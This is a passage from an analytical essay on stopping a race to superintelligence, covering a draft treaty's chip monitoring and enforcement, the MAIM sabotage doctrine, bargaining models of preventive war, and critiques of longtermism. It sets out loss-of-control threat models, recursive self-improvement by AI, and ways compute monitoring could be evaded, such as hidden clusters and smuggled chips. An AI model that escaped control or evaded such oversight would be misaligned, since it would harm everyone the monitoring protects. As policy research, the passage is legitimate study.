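When the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. But any member may attack on its own judgement, without a recommendation, if it has "credible evidence" of a prohibited project, whether or not the target has signed. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards. With a hundred members, this would be a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, although few of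 them would be able to attack a distant country.

The attacker may not annex territory, occupy it permanently or use the attack as a pretext for overthrowing the target's government. It must stop once the coalition has verified that the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate, but the target and its allies outside the agreement have made no such promise.

For most countries, the ban on sales would matter more than the threat of bombing. Members would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside the agreement. Chips usually last only a few years, so a holdout with no chip factories of its own would gradually lose its computing power even if no one attacked it. It could buy chips again by joining the agreement.

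A member that wanted to leave would also have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters, and the others could still attack it afterwards if it resumed development. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. They mention several stronger safeguards that they left out of the text, such as switches with which the United States and China could each permanently disable the other's clusters. The switches could make airstrikes unnecessary, but each government would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

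David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former enemies who face an urgent common threat. The comparison describes relations between the members well, but it fits the holdout less well, because it casts that state as the common threat when it might be trying to cure a disease and not see itself as a threat at all.

### Why chips are easy to count

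Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and track it to a declared site. China is developing its own supply chain, so their records would be badly incomplete without Chinese cooperation.

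Electricity use can also help reveal a hidden data centre. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Supplying that much power takes large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. A government could bury the lines, but satellite images would probably show the digging. It could also hide the chips in an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, which use similar amounts of power, so inspectors would have to visit those as well.

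Smaller clusters are harder to find but work more slowly, so Scher and colleagues scheduled the search by cluster size. Except for the very largest clusters, members would register clusters of each size at about the time they could reach the banned level of training.

| Size, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
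| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Uncertain |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |

The last row doesn't match the treaty text, which gives members only 120 days to find every cluster that needs registering. The two-year estimate is probably more realistic.

Inspectors would then have to make sure nobody used the registered chips for forbidden training. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one. If inspectors allowed only slow connections between the chips, a company could still run its existing models for customers but could hardly train new ones. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras, and repeat some of the declared calculations to check the results.

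Monitoring would be less intrusive if the chips could report securely on their own use. In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop such chips and make them secure enough to resist a capable government that feared getting caught. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent methods, including security features in the chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They thought states could eventually use these methods to check one another's compliance, but many of the devices did not yet exist or had never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Until the devices work, inspectors would have to be on site all the time, or the owners would have to switch the chips off.

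### What would defeat the monitoring

Better algorithms are the greatest threat to the scheme. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, in about two and a half years one H100 could do what 16 can do now, and a register that left out small clusters would be of little use. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

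They therefore want to restrict research as well as training, although they admit that this is normally a bad idea. Research is also much harder to check than training, because work on algorithms doesn't need a large power supply. Inspectors could perhaps interview and keep track of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a few of them might develop a new approach on ordinary computers.

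Chips that people already own are another problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China alone. Owners could hide such chips by dividing them into groups too small to require registration. The draft forbids linking these groups into a larger cluster, and bans research on training methods that would work well over slow connections. If somebody developed such a method anyway, inspectors would have to look for thousands of small rooms of chips.

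A finished model could also do dangerous work without further training, such as designing its successor. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues didn't think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Since then, AI companies have handed considerably more of their research to their own models. Inspectors would increasingly need to know what models were doing as well as whether anyone was training one, which would mean looking into every customer's work. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues maintain that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could make it less effective.

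Each of these changes would make AI harder to stop with airstrikes, like the assemblers in Bostrom's story. Governments would then be tempted to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong.

### A suspected cluster, step by step

Suppose a small country without nuclear weapons has refused to accept the limits. Satellite images show new cooling equipment at a disused fertiliser plant. The plant draws about 10 megawatts, which would be enough to run and cool 10,000 H100 chips. The numbers that follow are invented, but a government would need estimates of the same kind.

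Analysts first have to estimate whether the plant contains a cluster. Suppose one in 50 similar sites does, so the odds are 1 to 49. Sales records then show that a dealer has lost track of 10,000 chips, which is ten times as likely if the country has a secret cluster. The odds become 10 to 49, or about 17 per cent. Later an engineer defects and describes rows of servers inside the plant. If such a story is 20 times as likely when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 200 to 49, or about 80 per cent. The last step assumes that the engineer wasn't also the source of the sales records.

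The coalition asks to inspect the plant. It offers to let the country keep its chips under monitoring, and buy more, if it joins the agreement. The government refuses, saying it uses the plant for weather forecasts and military work. Because the country never signed the agreement, it does not have a member's duty to let inspectors in.

Next the coalition has to estimate how long it can wait. With 10,000 H100s, the country could exceed the training limit in 28 hours, which is less time than a member would have to acknowledge a complaint. So the coalition can't expect to respond quickly enough to prevent a violation. But a model slightly over the limit would probably be no more dangerous than many that were public in 2025. A training run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the cluster nearly four months, and one a thousand times larger would take more than three years. If the real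 danger begins far above the limit, there is plenty of time for sanctions. Nobody knows where it begins, so it is hard to choose a deadline.

If the coalition decides to wait, it can freeze the government's assets, restrict trade and appeal to the Security Council. Because the United States and China lead the coalition, only Russia, Britain or France might veto a resolution, so the Council might well authorise force against a small country. But waiting also gives the country time to move the chips. Ten thousand H100s fit into 1,250 ordinary servers, which a convoy of lorries could take away in a night. The coalition could watch the roads, sabotage the servers with malware or damage the plant's electrical substation. Disabling the substation would stop the training for weeks or months and might not kill anyone, although the country could bring in generators.

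If these measures fail, the coalition must decide whether to bomb the plant. There is an 80 per cent chance that it contains a cluster. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that any such cluster is training a general-purpose AI, and a 5 per cent chance that this training would produce a superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Multiplying these gives a 2 per cent chance of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect it to kill everyone, so they would also put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would put it at 0.2 per cent.

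Neither figure is a "high probability", so Bostrom's 2002 rule would forbid the attack, but the expected-loss test would allow it. If bombing this country carried a one in a thousand risk of a nuclear war that killed a billion people, the attack would kill about a million people on average. If it also had an even chance of preventing the extinction of 8 billion people, it would save more people than it killed, on average, whenever the chance of extinction was above 0.025 per cent. If the country had nuclear weapons and the risk of nuclear war was 10 per cent, the threshold would be 2.5 per cent, and the attack would fail the test even on Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

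The draft agreement requires credible evidence of a prohibited activity and a response that is necessary and proportionate. But it defines any unauthorised AI development that exceeds its limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence. Members therefore wouldn't have to show what the training was for, and the text doesn't expressly require members to estimate whether the project could succeed. A weather service that trained a large language model to explain its forecasts could meet the definition.

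A reasonable argument for being this strict is that if the coalition tolerated every cluster with only a 2 per cent chance of ending in disaster, other countries would build their own, and with a hundred independent clusters the chance of at least one disaster would be 87 per cent. A limit on computing power, like a speed limit, has to apply to people who are probably harmless. This justifies enforcing the limit every time, but it doesn't justify using bombs to do so. In this example the coalition should cut off the electricity, keep up the sanctions and go on watching the roads. It would have a much stronger case for an airstrike if cutting the power had failed and it learned that the country was months into an enormous training run or that its models were rapidly improving themselves.

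Even after a successful strike, pilots could not tell whether the country had removed the chips or copied the model's weights beforehand. Under the draft, the attacker must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, but someone would probably have to enter the country to confirm that.

### The draft and Bostrom's conditions

The draft addresses the complaint that Bostrom's 2002 test for aggression could apply to the leader of his own coalition. Under it, the United States and China would stop their own large training runs and admit each other's inspectors before making demands of anyone else. This would give them a much better claim to be acting in the common interest.

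It also includes limits that Bostrom didn't mention, such as the ban on permanent occupation and the review of each attack. Like him, Scher and colleagues would let countries keep the technology under supervision, make the rules on force public in advance, and treat force as a last resort except in emergencies.

In other respects the draft is more permissive. Bostrom required a high probability of existential catastrophe, whereas the draft presumes that a violation of its limits has a dangerous purpose. Bostrom also wrote that compensating the people of the attacked country might be appropriate. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners who hand in their chips, but the draft offers nothing to the families of people killed in a strike. The only remedy it provides for a mistaken attack is the Council's power to punish the attacker, and the United States or China could veto its own punishment.

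The controls would also last longer than Bostrom seems to have intended for his. He wanted controls to remain until a defence against replicators was ready. Scher and colleagues want theirs to remain until researchers have shown for years that they can make advanced AI safe, which they think could take decades. A threat of force lasting decades will probably have to survive many changes of government, including some that bring in leaders with little interest in AI safety or restraint.

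### The diplomacy of 2026

No government has accepted anything like this agreement. The closest U.S. equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't bind any foreign government. It also doesn't create a register of chips, for which Nvidia's signature would be valuable.

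Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios (2026) reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Neither the channel nor the talks give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres, or set penalties for a third country that builds a dangerous system.

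Scher and colleagues expected diplomacy to begin this modestly. They sketch a path on which the United States and China first issue joint declarations and set up secure lines between officials. The two governments then exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other of large training runs, and they negotiate binding limits only after that. The incident channel resembles one of the early steps. An exchange of lists would be a much better sign that enforceable limits were coming, because a government that wanted to keep the option of cheating would be reluctant to reveal where its chips were.

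Trump has shown no interest in limits. The weekend before he signed the accord, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). An intelligence chief would be well placed to find hidden clusters abroad, but there is currently no agreed limit to enforce.

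## Could the threat of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

The threat of sabotage might slow a race to superintelligence, but governments couldn't rely on it to stop one. It is most likely to work against a large, visible project that takes years. A rival might instead pull ahead through a better algorithm, which satellites can't detect. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could also start a nuclear war.

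Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known plan of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data, when the paper came out in March. Under their plan, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. The simplest form of MAIM requires only that each state understand what the others would do, whereas MIRI's draft agreement would need signatures and inspectors before it could work.

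### Why a rival would fear falling behind

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a state builds a superintelligence, its rivals have reason to be afraid whether or not the state keeps control of it. A state that keeps control could use it to invent weapons faster than anyone else could copy them. Some, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure, might let the state overpower other countries while leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. Others might defeat those deterrents by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down every missile fired in reply. If the state loses control, the AI might kill everyone.

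In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get that far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. The answer depends on "intelligence recursion", the term Hendrycks and colleagues use for AI systems designing their own successors without human help. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. A country that began six months ahead and kept up that pace for another six months would be five years ahead of a rival still working at the old speed.

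Competition could also make governments more reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control of the AI if they thought a rival would otherwise win.

They were arguing partly against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had recommended to Congress. China could see such a project from space, and they doubt that China would wait for the result without acting. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had already made the related argument that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, the reasons for racing are also reasons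 for the other side to go to war.

### From espionage to airstrikes

The proposed responses escalate in stages. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building. It can then covertly interfere with training so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. If that isn't enough, it can openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, first with malicious software and then with missiles or bombs. The final stage is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary.

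They claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, whether or not anyone has adopted it as a policy. Large data centres are easy to find, and no country can reliably defend them against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, and the owner would struggle to expand it afterwards.

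So a determined state could probably disable a rival's largest project, at least for a while, but it is less clear that it would. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Russell's proposals about the Soviet Union and American plans against China's nuclear programme as precedents, but neither led to an attack. Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis, one of the MIRI researchers behind the draft agreement, doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered these and other critics in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They point out that spies and military hackers need little encouragement, because penetrating rivals' technology is their job even in quiet times. That is convincing for less escalatory steps, but an attack that risks war with a nuclear power needs a president or party leader who believes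 in the danger.

Chinese leaders may not believe that superintelligence is coming. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists what has to be true for China to attack. One requirement is that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, but many influential people there doubt that today's language models will ever lead to superintelligence. China might also prefer to let the Americans spend the money, then steal the results and put them to better use.

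### Keeping the standoff stable

The superpowers had to work to maintain MAD. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that nobody will fortify giant data centres. They also want governments to agree on what each step on the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. Finally, they want governments to improve their cyberweapons so that they have less need for bombs.

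To protect bystanders, states would also build data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, so that an attacker could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting and report whether a site complied without revealing its secrets. Rivals could even install off-switches that they controlled jointly. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope states will use the time to build better ways of checking on one another.

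Some of these measures have drawbacks. A strike on a data centre in a desert would endanger fewer civilians, which also makes it easier for a government to order one. And a state that leaves its most valuable computers exposed has to trust its rivals not to attack them for some other reason, such as a war over Taiwan. Iran, for example, attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

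### Different from Bostrom's case

Bostrom wanted force to be used to save humanity, whereas a state that follows MAIM mainly wants to save itself. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, notes that in national security an "existential threat" can mean a country's loss of power. By that standard, China could sabotage even a safe American project, because the resulting superintelligence would still put America in charge. The two arguments overlap only where a rival fears that the builder will lose control of its superintelligence.

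Bostrom's holdout could also be a small country, whereas MAIM mainly concerns two nuclear powers, the United States and China. He kept force as a last resort, but under MAIM the threat is permanent and covert sabotage comes early. MAIM is fairer in one respect, because each side accepts that the other may sabotage its projects too.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in a version of Bostrom's "act of aggression" argument, that the bid for total dominance is the unilateral and coercive act, and that the saboteur is defending itself. The argument fits MAIM better than it fits Bostrom's story, where the target had no hostile intentions towards anyone. But few governments would admit to seeking total dominance. The United States and China would each say that its companies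 were building useful products, and each could sabotage the other and call it self-defence.

### Why a declining state may attack early

MAIM assumes that a state about to lose its position will act while it still can. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon explained why this can be rational even if both sides would do better with a deal. A rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but nobody can make it keep the promise.

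Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, for a total of 2. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. One state is declining, and its chance of winning a war falls from 70 per cent in the first period to 10 per cent in the second. War costs that state *c* in either period.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − *c*, or 1.4 − *c*. If it waits, its rival can give it at most all of today's prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival only has to offer what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 0.1 − *c*. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1 − *c*, so the state attacks.

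A binding promise would prevent the war. If the rival could guarantee the declining state the whole first prize and 0.4 of the second, the declining state would get 1.4 without fighting. The rival would keep 0.6, its average winnings from a war, and would also avoid the cost of war. But the rival will be strong enough in the second period to take nearly everything, and the declining state knows this.

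Decline alone isn't enough to cause an attack. If the chance of winning later is 0.5 instead of 0.1, waiting is worth up to 1.5 − *c* and the state waits. With a 0.7 chance of winning now, attacking and waiting are worth the same when the later chance is 0.4.

These calculations assume that war would do little enough damage for the declining state to fight later if it must. If *c* is more than 0.1, a war in the second period isn't worth fighting when the chance of winning is only 0.1, so the rival doesn't need to offer anything. Waiting is then worth 1, and attacking now is better than waiting only if *c* is below 0.4, a fifth of everything at stake. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, so the argument for an early attack applies between nuclear powers only if leaders expect to avoid nuclear war or think that falling behind would be about as bad.

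The example also shows why sabotage is appealing. If damaging a few data centres kept the later chance at 0.5, the declining state would no longer have a reason to go to war. Sabotage would then be a less destructive substitute for war, provided that the victim did not treat it as the start of a war.

### Would AI shift power that far?

Fearon himself doubts that AI would cause such a steep decline, as he explains in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most tasks about as well as people, but Fearon uses the term to include superintelligence. He argues that nuclear weapons let a weak country destroy a strong one's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy,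 yet its nuclear forces make it quite safe from invasion.

AI could undo this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and Fearon can't see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success. The other side could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't be enough, because missiles aren't the only way to deliver a bomb.

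If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the AI race will lose influence and perhaps some marginal territory, but nobody will be able to conquer it. He concludes that the fear of a rival's "wonder weapons" doesn't justify preemptive attacks. He also objects to arguments that assume AI can do anything physics allows. If people may imagine any threat, he writes, the only rational course is to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary.

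Fearon admits that he can set only loose limits on what a superintelligence might do and says he has no considered view on AI that threatens security by acting on its own. His argument therefore gives governments a reason to worry less about a rival winning the race, but not about a rival losing control of its AI.

Leaders may also attack because of a danger that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the technology can do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for RAND and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's later version, *Evaluating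 the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

The bargaining example suggests one reason. A state that already had a monopoly might have a 95 per cent chance of winning a war now and 50 per cent once its rival caught up. Attacking would be worth 1.9 − *c* and waiting at most 1.5 − *c*. A laggard whose chance was about to fall from 50 to 10 per cent would get 1 − *c* by attacking, less than it could get by waiting. The laggard has more to fear but is in a worse position to fight. MAIM concentrates on an attack by the laggard, but the leader may be the more dangerous party.

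The newsletter Import AI concluded from RAND's study that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make a preventive attack more likely, but that keeping them ignorant seems crazy. MAIM presents the same dilemma because it deters states only if leaders take superintelligence seriously enough to sabotage a nuclear power's project.

### Red lines

A threat deters only if the other side knows roughly what would cause it to be carried out. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but people can disagree about whether an AI project is "destabilizing". Several critics have therefore objected that MAIM has no red lines.

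Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a clear threshold for sabotage, the intelligence recursion. They say disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation entirely by themselves. They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja accept, however, that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless.

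The comparison with attacks on power grids is only partly convincing, because a government knows whether it has ordered such an attack, but a company can drift into a recursion by handing one research task after another to AI. An American lab might think that weekly human approval meant it had not started a recursion, and Chinese intelligence might disagree.

A written agreement would help. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes a preemptive strike from a threat that enforces known rules. A coalition enforcing rules can point to a safety standard that somebody has broken, while preemption arises partly because no such standard exists. Without an agreed standard, MAIM is closer to preemption.

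### What rivals can see

A state also has to find out when a rival has crossed the threshold for sabotage. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks MAIM relies too heavily on counting chips and data centres, because progress may come from better algorithms or more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using. The release surprised senior American officials and perhaps their intelligence agencies.

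Misjudging a rival's progress in either direction could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and begin sabotage. Or they might miss a new design that put China ahead. China, for its part, would have to monitor at least a dozen American laboratories that develop frontier models, some of them at several sites. Monitoring also creates a risk of theft, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its advances. The rival in turn has good reason to spread false information that makes it look further behind.

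Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they say it would do so in any race to superintelligence, and they present MAIM's inspections as a way to reduce the problem. That is fair, although poor visibility does more harm to a policy that depends on timely sabotage than to one that doesn't. If an alarming report turns out to be wrong, a government that attacked a data centre in response may have started a war, while one that strengthened its own defences has wasted some money.

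Proponents also hope that pressure will persuade states to accept inspectors. Iraq readmitted inspectors under threat of war in 2002, but the bombing of Iran has reduced inspectors' access there. Carrying out an attack may therefore undo the access gained by threatening it.

### Whether sabotage would hurt enough

Rehman and colleagues doubt that even a credible threat would deter a state bent on building superintelligence, because under MAIM that state may lose only its project, which it would also lose by giving up. Under MAD, by contrast, a country that attacks loses its cities. Abecassis similarly argues that an attack wouldn't do enough harm to deter a state from racing.

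The threat of sabotage is less likely to deter a country that expects a very large prize. If the country thinks success is worth a hundred times what its project costs, the project is worth trying unless rivals have at least a 99 per cent chance of stopping it. Few intelligence agencies could guarantee those odds, especially against several projects at once.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM as though it were a threat of retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which were meant to prevent Iran from succeeding rather than to punish it afterwards. They say MAIM can be useful even if a rival keeps racing, because the rival has to divert money from research to protect its data centres, may choose less dangerous methods, and shows other states what it intends by refusing to negotiate. They don't believe a state would race on at all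 costs if it expected this response.

This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, which is what most past attacks on nuclear programmes achieved. But delaying a programme achieves much less than deterrence is supposed to. Saddam Hussein responded to the loss of his reactor with a larger, secret programme, and a government that believed superintelligence was within reach would have at least as strong a reason to try again.

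Secrecy causes another difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney object that a victim may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because a country that expects sabotage has less reason to start, whoever the saboteur is. But they also want states to use early, mild attacks to signal their growing discomfort, and a victim learns very little from an anonymous attack. Large training runs often go wrong without sabotage, so engineers might spend weeks looking for a bug without suspecting an attack.

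### Speed

Abecassis warns that a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections are that this would take months to years. They suggest that if those projections are wrong, states could agree on earlier red lines with a wider safety margin.

Even the slower projections leave less time than they seem to. If research is running at ten times its former speed, a government that takes two months to confirm a report and choose a response will face an AI that has made 20 months of progress at the old rate. Drawing the line earlier would leave enough time, but more harmless projects would cross it, and it would be less believable that anyone would risk war over a project that did.

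Arnold describes how fear of a sudden breakthrough could lead to war. Each side worries that the other will attack it if it seems close to superintelligence, so each has a reason to attack first. Both understand this, which increases the pressure. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments are guessing at one another's progress, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Her argument depends on openness, because a fast race in secret would still leave governments guessing, and a rival might be years ahead by the time they found out.

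### Escalation between nuclear powers

Rehman and colleagues fear that a state with poor intelligence will attack too early and that the victim will retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from building superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They argue that an agreed escalation ladder at least gives frightened governments other steps to take before missile strikes.

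Abandoning MAIM would not make everyone safe, as the reply says, but publicly preparing to sabotage a rival can add to the danger as well as manage it. If Chinese software disabled a power plant that supplied both a data centre and a city, American commanders would have to decide within hours whether the sabotage was a limited warning about AI or the start of a wider attack. An agreed escalation ladder would help them only if they trusted China not to escalate further.

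MAD was fairly stable because waiting was fairly safe. A country with missile submarines could survive a first strike and retaliate later, so it did not need to act on an uncertain warning. MAIM lacks this advantage, because a state that waits too long may find its rival unstoppable. Hendrycks and Khoja find such comparisons unhelpful. They note that MAD has succeeded even though reality often strained its assumptions, and that MAIM needs to last only for some years, until states can build something more reliable. The shorter period does lower the total risk. If the standoff carried a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war each year, the total would be about 10 per cent over five years and 33 per cent over twenty. But 10 per cent is still a large risk to take for a delay, unless states use the delay well.

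### Resilience instead of threats

Some researchers at RAND would rather discourage attacks than threaten them. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways to discourage a preventive attack on AI. A government can protect its facilities so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or give its rivals reasons to accept the status quo, such as a share of the technology. The first conflicts with MAIM, under which states are supposed to leave their largest data centres vulnerable.

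In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published in April, develops a similar idea for the United States. It calls for the country to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

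Resilience makes sense if Fearon is right that a rival's superintelligence would leave nuclear deterrence intact. It would also reduce the damage from a mistaken attack. But it offers little protection if a rival loses control of an AI that can kill everyone, since a state that guards its own data centres would still be exposed to an accident in a rival's.

Governments share an interest in preventing that accident. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between rivals. When the model includes risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse or AI that doesn't do what its makers intended, the players cooperate under some conditions. If Chinese and American leaders both thought that a recursion would probably escape control, each side would have a reason not to start one, even without threats to its data centres.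 Sabotage would matter most if only one side believed this.

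## Does the argument license militarism?

As Bostrom wrote it, the argument would justify very few wars, because he allowed force only where inaction would very probably lead to existential catastrophe and all persuasion had failed. The danger is that a government could use his conclusion to justify force without meeting those conditions. Most critics who fear this write about longtermism in general, and few discuss section 9.3 of the 2002 paper, where he recommends force.

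In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say they think that scholars who recommend surveillance and preemptive attacks based on thought experiments could help create "the very dystopias they fear". They quote Bostrom's claim that the "mere decision" to develop a hazardous technology is an act of aggression, but they cut the words "in the absence of sufficient regulation" from the middle of it. Their summary partly makes up for this by specifying technologies that no treaty controls. But it omits his requirements that persuasion fail first and that catastrophe be highly probable, so a reader would think Bostrom had permitted many more attacks than he did.

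### Vast stakes

The best-known critic is Émile Torres, who in 2021 published essays in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* and a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* The title quotes Bostrom's 2002 remark that, for humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argues that if people who might one day exist count as much as people alive now, there are so many of them that protecting them could excuse almost anything.

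Torres illustrates this with two imaginary people. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in exactly a thousand years. Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born then. If both acts lose the same amount of happiness, someone who cares only about the total amount of happiness in the world must think them equally bad. On that view, if it is right to torture Joey to stop him, it is also right to torture Suzy to stop her. Torres thinks torturing Suzy could never be permissible, since the people whose births she prevents will never exist and so can't suffer.

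The philosopher Peter Singer repeated Torres's warning that October in an article about longtermism, which did not discuss section 9.3. He wrote that thinking in terms of existential risk can make other problems seem tiny "while providing a rationale for doing almost anything" to help humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. Singer is a utilitarian and accepts much of the reasoning he was warning about. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the study of existential risk, quotes an earlier article in which Singer and two co-authors say that the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of all future generations. He objects to what people might do for the sake of those generations.

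Torres has also criticised the recommendation itself, writing that Bostrom endorses preemptive war "to ensure that we create a posthuman civilization". Bostrom does hope for such a civilisation, in which people have used technology to overcome their biological limits, but in section 9.3 he justifies the attack by the need to prevent "the destruction of humankind". The replicators in his story would kill everyone alive, and someone who gave no weight to future people could still think that reason enough to attack. The charge about vast stakes therefore mostly does not apply to section 9.3.

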